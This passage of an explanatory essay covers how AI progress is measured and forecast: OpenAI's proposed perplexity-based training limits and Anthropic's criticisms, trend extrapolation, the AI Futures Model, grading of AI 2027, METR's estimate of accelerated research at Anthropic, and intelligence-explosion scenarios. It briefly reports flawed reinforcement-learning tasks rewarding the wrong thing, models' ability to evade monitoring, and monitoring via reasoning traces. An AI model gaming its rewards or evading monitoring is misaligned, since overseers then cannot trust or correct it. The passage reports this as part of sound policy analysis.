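If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the loss is 0.77 and the perplexity is 2.15. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity or, when they measure it before reinforcement learning, pretraining loss.

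overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. The last two columns below assume natural logarithms, as in the formula:

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
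| Range where OpenAI expects more transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

These small differences multiply over a passage, so a model at 0.76 would assign a 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that a model at 0.99 would.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures and explained the choice of measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a huge amount of data, and that most other techniques make use of what it has learned. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit to stopping at a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. One example of such a milestone is a successor to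 the current method of monitoring models by reading their step-by-step reasoning.

Nobody knows what a model can do at a given perplexity until someone trains it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. It also notes that OpenAI's set of unseen text is small, and that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement.

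### Kaplan's criticisms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

A limit on pretraining loss would not account for gains from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's curve, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together although they are almost three years apart.

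In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on pretraining would stretch two years of progress to a little under four, a useful delay but far from a halt. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to them. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would probably put much more effort into everything else.

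Kaplan's second criticism is that a company could easily make its score look worse without making its model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would give some tokens a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite too. An auditor would notice that trick, but could find it much harder to tell whether an unusual choice of training data was cheating.

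Scores can also differ without any cheating. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. This is the easiest problem to solve, because auditors could test every model on the same text and divide its total loss by the number of characters.

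Kaplan's third criticism is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make a model behave in ways its developers didn't intend. Reinforcement learning trains a model to do what its tasks reward, and a badly designed task can reward the wrong thing. Anthropic has thousands of these training tasks, and 凤凰网 reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is his most serious criticism, because a safety measure that encouraged riskier training could do harm even if every company obeyed it.

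Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how they divide their compute, which might show whether a company under a pretraining limit is shifting its effort elsewhere.

Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that companies could also use the waiting period to find better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call this buildup of unused methods an overhang. If someone steals the methods or a company breaks the agreement, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit because they think the delay is worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. They would prefer a limit that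 also restricts research on better training algorithms, with an outside body to judge compliance.

OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. If companies agreed on a limit and kept to it even when one of them could have gained a lead by breaking it, that would be much better evidence than cloning or Concorde that the technical path is not inevitable.

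## Forecasting the next stage from the map

Whether AI companies need to agree on a pace depends on how AI would develop without an agreement. Forecasters can use a stage map to predict this by extending a trend, reasoning from earlier transitions, or modeling how reaching one milestone speeds up progress toward the next.

### Extending a trend

People often draw a trend forecast as a single line with no margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out the margin by treating a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

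y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks in this model don't wear off. If a shortage raises the cost this year, next year's cost starts from the higher level.

The forecaster takes the average change over the last m years and extends it τ years into the future. The variance of the error is then about

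K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from shocks that will accumulate before the forecast date. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the trend from only m years of data, since a small mistake in the yearly rate causes a larger forecast error the further the forecaster extends the trend.

Suppose K is 0.2 and the forecaster uses ten years of data to look ten years ahead. The variance is 0.04 × (10 + 10), or 0.8, so the standard deviation is 0.89. Since y is a logarithm, the typical error is a factor of e^0.89, or about 2.4 either way. The same calculation for other dates gives:

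| Years ahead | Shocks (τ) | Error in the trend (τ²/m) | Typical error, either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.4 times |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 4.7 times |
| 30 | 30 | 90 | 8.9 times |

These figures assume that the forecaster knows K. Estimating K from the same ten years raises the typical ten-year error to a factor of about 2.8, and a 95% range would extend by a factor of about 7.6 in either direction.

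An error of this size matters less when the technology improves quickly. Over the 38 years of data on transistors, the logarithm of their price fell by about 0.50 a year, with a K of 0.24. Those figures give a ten-year forecast of a 148-fold fall in price, with a typical error of a factor of 2.3 or 2.4, so the forecast is useful even if it misses by that much. The logarithm of aluminium's price fell by only 0.02 a year, with a K of 0.08. Its ten-year forecast is an 18% fall in price, with a typical error of about a third, so the price could easily rise instead.

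Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by pretending to be at many past dates and forecasting what came next. Errors caused by sudden changes of trend counted like any others. The test was somewhat generous because they had dropped 13 of the original 66 technologies for not showing a clear fall in cost, including nuclear electricity. Someone making a forecast in 1960 couldn't have known to exclude nuclear power, and experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for decades.

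The forecaster also has to choose which years to use, and for AI this choice has mattered a great deal. In March 2025 METR put the longest 50% time horizon at about 50 minutes. At the average rate since 2019, a doubling every seven months, horizons would have reached six hours by November 2026. At the faster rate of 2024, a doubling about every four months, they would have reached 27 hours. The actual figure was about a working week. METR has changed its tasks since March 2025, so the comparison is rough, but a forecast from the longer record would have been much further off than one from the 2024 rate.

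### How older forecasts scored

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived on time. About 80% of the forecasts for computers and communications were correct, compared with less than 50% in every other field. Kahn and Wiener correctly expected home computers and pocket telephones, for example, but also expected programmed dreams and the use of artificial moons to light large areas at night.

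Albright's explanation was that computing and communications had long, steady trends of falling cost and rising capability, which a forecaster could extend. This gives more reason for confidence in forecasts of AI's abilities, which depend on computing, than in forecasts of what AI will do to medicine, transport or energy. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts fit the same pattern, as they were much better on the technology than on its social effects.

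Forecasts of human-level AI have a worse record. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions going back to 1950. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made, and experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts. None of these forecasters had a steadily measured quantity to extrapolate to a defined threshold. Forecasters now have several such quantities but still disagree about the thresholds.

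### Reasoning from past transitions

A forecaster who expects a change of trend can look at how earlier transitions went. Hanson did this to estimate the speed of the next growth mode, and others do it when they use the spacing of the first five technological revolutions to date a sixth.

Past transitions give little support for a forecast of the next one because there are so few of them. If the next transition is no different in kind from n earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all n + 1, so the chance that it falls outside the range of the earlier ones is 2/(n + 1). That chance is one in two for Hanson's three earlier speed-ups, and two in five for the four gaps between Perez's five revolutions. Reducing it to one in ten would take 19 past transitions, and nobody has a list that long without counting things that hardly resemble each other.

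Past transitions are a better guide to the order of events than to their dates. For example, factories installed electric motors well before output per hour rose sharply. To predict dates, a forecaster needs some account of what drives the transition.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has built the most detailed public model of this kind. In it, people and AI systems write code that researchers use to run experiments on new training methods. How much they learn from each experiment depends on research taste, the skill of choosing what to test and interpreting the results. Better methods and more computing power produce better AI, which then does more of the coding and has better research taste.

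The model runs through three stages:

1. AI takes over coding, until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone.
2. AI's research taste improves, until it reaches Superhuman AI Researcher.
3. AI does the research and goes on to superintelligence, quickly if its taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, and slowly otherwise.

The date of the first milestone depends on how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, which nobody can observe. Lifland and colleagues originally estimated this amount from time horizons. In August 2026 they added one method based on coding uplift and another based on AI companies' revenue. They found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than three separate forecasts would be, because each method only sets one number in the same model.

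A simpler version extends coding uplift alone. From Kokotajlo's figure of 2 for present uplift, an Automated Coder is 4.2 doublings away. At his doubling time of five months, that takes 21 months, which gives May 2028. With the same doubling time, starting from METR's highest figure of 1.2 would give May 2029, and the Anthropic staff survey's figure of 4 would give September 2027.

Surveys like that one are an unreliable starting point. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk. It cited the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, as well as earlier research showing that people judge their own speed-up poorly. A constant bias would affect the estimated doubling time less than the estimated level, but nobody knows whether the bias is constant.

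Here are the three forecasters' overall dates for an Automated Coder in August 2026, assuming that companies go as fast as they can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

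The three work together and share a model, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. The model makes it easier to see which assumptions matter, but people who use it can still disagree widely about them.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

The same group published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *AI 2027* also includes many numerical predictions about earlier developments, so people can check its accuracy before then.

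*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario's takeoff begins about 21 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of the pace, it would begin after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they forecast that takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

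The average covers very different results:

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The best coding score was 72% when the scenario's forecast began, so it rose only about a fifth as much as predicted. Time horizons at an 80% success rate grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the group's published curve, which contained an error. The group had also overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. By its revised estimates, AI helped them about as much at the end of the year as the scenario had assumed it did at the start.

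The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. By July, later data had moved the category-based grade towards 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%.

They also judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace. For instance, as the scenario predicted, agents marketed as personal assistants struggled to find users, while coding agents began to change programming. They were grading their own work, and descriptions are easier to grade generously than numbers. Even so, the scenario contained enough numbers to calculate that progress was running at three-quarters of the predicted speed, and most technology forecasts contain too few for such a calculation.

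A scenario can also be slow on average and still be right about the feedback loop. In November 2026, new evidence suggested that the loop was running ahead of schedule.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI, which took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

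METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, not messier work, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Different ways of measuring the change give quite different results:

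| Measurement | Speed-up since October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

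In April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to models trained to reason step by step. METR's baseline falls almost entirely in that faster period, so a doubling since then comes on top of the earlier acceleration. But people invented the new kind of training, so progress can speed up without AI doing the research.

METR guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. It thinks other causes probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough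 to speed up progress much.

Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The agreement between the two organizations allowed METR to say that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than silent redaction, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the question that matters most for forecasting.

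In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) criticises Anthropic's own account. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it put its central estimate just below two and said it might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was literally consistent with the central estimate, but it would have led readers to assume a much lower number.

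The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets the threshold when capabilities are advancing twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

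Commercial motives could bias the evidence in either direction. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Fast progress appeals to investors, but crossing a safety threshold creates obligations and unwelcome attention.

### From doubled progress to faster researchers

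If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra's argument goes as follows:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If algorithms normally supply half of it and the growth of compute doesn't change, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they normally supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough.
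2. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and multiply together, tripling the output with the same compute takes nine times the work. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more work still, perhaps ten times the old amount.

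This is close to the 12-fold uplift that some Anthropic staff report informally. The agreement is suggestive, but both numbers could be wrong, because METR has found such reports unreliable and the second step assumes that extra work can make up for scarce compute indefinitely. If the need for experiments limits research more than this assumes, even a 100-fold speed-up in researchers' work might not triple the output, and something other than labour would have to explain METR's result.

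Cotra worries more about compounding, in which better AI speeds up the researchers, who then produce better AI sooner. A simple extrapolation of this loop reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He grants that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear. A bottleneck is hard to observe before anyone reaches it, so failing to see one is only moderate evidence that none exists.

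### How the forecast changed

Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling and the causes multiply, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Replacing the 2 with METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives a factor of 1.2 to 2.4.

A speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It was also a failure for the group's own model, since three months earlier even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways to turn the new evidence into a date for Superhuman AI Researcher:

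| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only runs of the full model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

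The full model gives the earliest date partly because it includes further automation, which most of the simple extensions leave out. Its date is later if its runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

All the forecasters in the group now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They don't think companies are on track to make such a system safe, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

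They changed their minds a lot because of one report, and most of its best evidence is secret. Suppose someone starts from the model's 4% probability that AI has produced a 1.7-fold speed-up, and thinks METR's findings would be ten times as likely if it really had. The odds rise from 4:96 to 40:96, a probability of about 29%. Keeping only the model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up effectively raises the probability to 100%.

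There is a good argument for going well above 29%, because a big surprise also casts doubt on the model that produced the 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion. Most of the simple extensions point to 2027 without relying on that model, but they mostly draw on the same few months at one company, so a mistake about that period would shift nearly all of them together. Most also extend a recent burst in a straight line or an exponential. The METR example from 2025, in which the burst did continue, shows how much depends on whether it does.

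### Explosions said to follow

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has mapped what could happen once AI does the research. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three feedback loops. AI can improve its own software, design better chips, and help build more chip factories. Each type of explosion adds a loop to the one before:

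| Explosion | What AI improves | What could limit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Algorithms and training | Compute for experiments; ideas getting harder to find |
| AI technology | Also chip designs | Time to make and test each new chip; physics |
| Full-stack | Also the number of chips | Factories, power stations and raw materials |

A software explosion could be the fastest, because it needs no new equipment. Whether it happens depends on what Forethought calls r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as good does twice as much research. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last one. If r is 1.2, close to Forethought's central estimate, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. If r is 0.8, each takes 19%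 longer, and progress slows.

The plausible range for r runs from well below 1 to well above it, so both the sign and the size of the effect are uncertain. In related work in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten.

Compute for experiments is the most disputed limit. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate whether researchers can make up for scarce compute. Researchers could do so in one version of the estimate, but not in another that accounted for how large experiments must be to yield useful results about the largest AI models. AI can help by choosing better experiments, but some questions about large models may require a large run.

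If software stalled, the other two loops could still work, but their explosions would start more slowly, because designing and making a new chip takes a year or more and building a leading chip factory takes several. They also have limits, and by the estimate given earlier, ordinary chips have room for only about eight more doublings of efficiency. Forethought thinks that all three loops together could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) before reaching physical limits. That is enough room for an explosion, but it isn't evidence that one will happen. At the recent rate of about 15-fold a year, growth that large would take 17 to 26 years even without acceleration.

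Davidson and Hadshar describe a further stage in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), in which AI and robots expand the whole physical economy. At first AI tells human workers what to do and how, and output could rise tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling about once a year. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do, though this depends on technology that nobody has.

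The yearly doubling is the easiest part to check against physics. Sunlight delivers about 1.7 × 10^17 watts to the Earth, roughly 9,000 times as much power as humanity uses. If energy use doubled every year along with the robots, it would reach that level in about 13 years. By then, the industrial explosion would have to move into space, become far more efficient or slow down. Long before then, it would need huge amounts of land and materials, and everyone who objected to their use would have to agree or be defeated.

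### The forecast of slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on past transitions to forecast that AI will transform the economy over decades. An IMF article (2025) similarly suggests that AI may rival steam, electricity and computing but that, judging by history, its full economic effect will take a long time to arrive.

This forecast is compatible with a software explosion, because AI research could speed up long before the wider economy adapted. But it conflicts with an industrial explosion, because physical output could not rise tenfold within a few years if ordinary firms took decades to reorganise. People who expect an industrial explosion can reply that AI-run companies would replace slow ones instead of waiting for them. Newer companies have replaced slow ones in retail and media, but this is hard to picture in electricity supply or housing, where land and permits often matter more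 than management.

Comparing *AI 2027* with what happened in 2025 gives some evidence against slow diffusion. AI revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while several technical measures were behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo also cite a survey in which forecasters underestimated AI companies' 2025 revenue by about half. People were quicker to pay for AI than forecasters expected, but the evidence is limited because paying for a tool is much easier than reorganising a firm around it.

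The two forecasts make clearly different predictions for the years after a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. If output per worker outside the technology industry were still growing at its usual rate five years later, the forecast of an industrial explosion would look badly wrong. If robot factories were doubling every year by then, the history of the electric motor would have been a poor guide. Until the researcher arrives, ordinary growth figures can't show which forecast is right.

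### Can history help at all?

In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, published in October 2026, the economic historian Adam Tooze argues that the historical parallels people draw in such debates make them underestimate both the danger and how new the situation is. People who feel uncertain, he says, look for a parallel and find a story whose ending reassures them. When they compare the present to fascism or the nuclear arms race, they already know that fascism lost and that the nuclear rivals avoided a nuclear war.

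Tooze's example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, which people often compare to the race to build AI. He thinks the comparison obscures who is paying. The government ran the Manhattan Project, whereas AI is financed by private fortunes and risky debt. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market.

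This is a good criticism of choosing parallels for comfort, and it applies to slow diffusion, one of the more reassuring forecasts. It applies much less to the AI Futures Project, whose forecast is frightening. But frightening forecasts can be just as tempting as comforting ones, and Henry Adams and von Foerster both predicted dramatic changes for dates that have now passed.

Tooze's argument doesn't remove the need to forecast. A government that treats AI as wholly new still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for 2027 and how much on preparing for 2050, and its decision reflects some view of how likely each date is. Refusing to compare AI with anything is also a forecast, but nobody can score it later because it usually has no stated probabilities.

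Comparison can also work better than its critics expect. Farmer and Lafond accept that every technology has its own particular circumstances, yet they could forecast costs with a known margin of error while ignoring those circumstances. They had 53 technologies and thousands of forecasts to test. Nobody has comparable data for the arrival of a new stage, so a forecaster does better to use several comparisons, state a probability for each outcome, and use wider margins of error.

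Tooze's point about money also matters for the 2027 forecast, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If stopping the boom would cause a crash, governments and companies have a strong reason to let it continue. But a crash with another cause could slow AI by cutting off the money for new data centres, and none of the extrapolations to 2027 allows for a crash.
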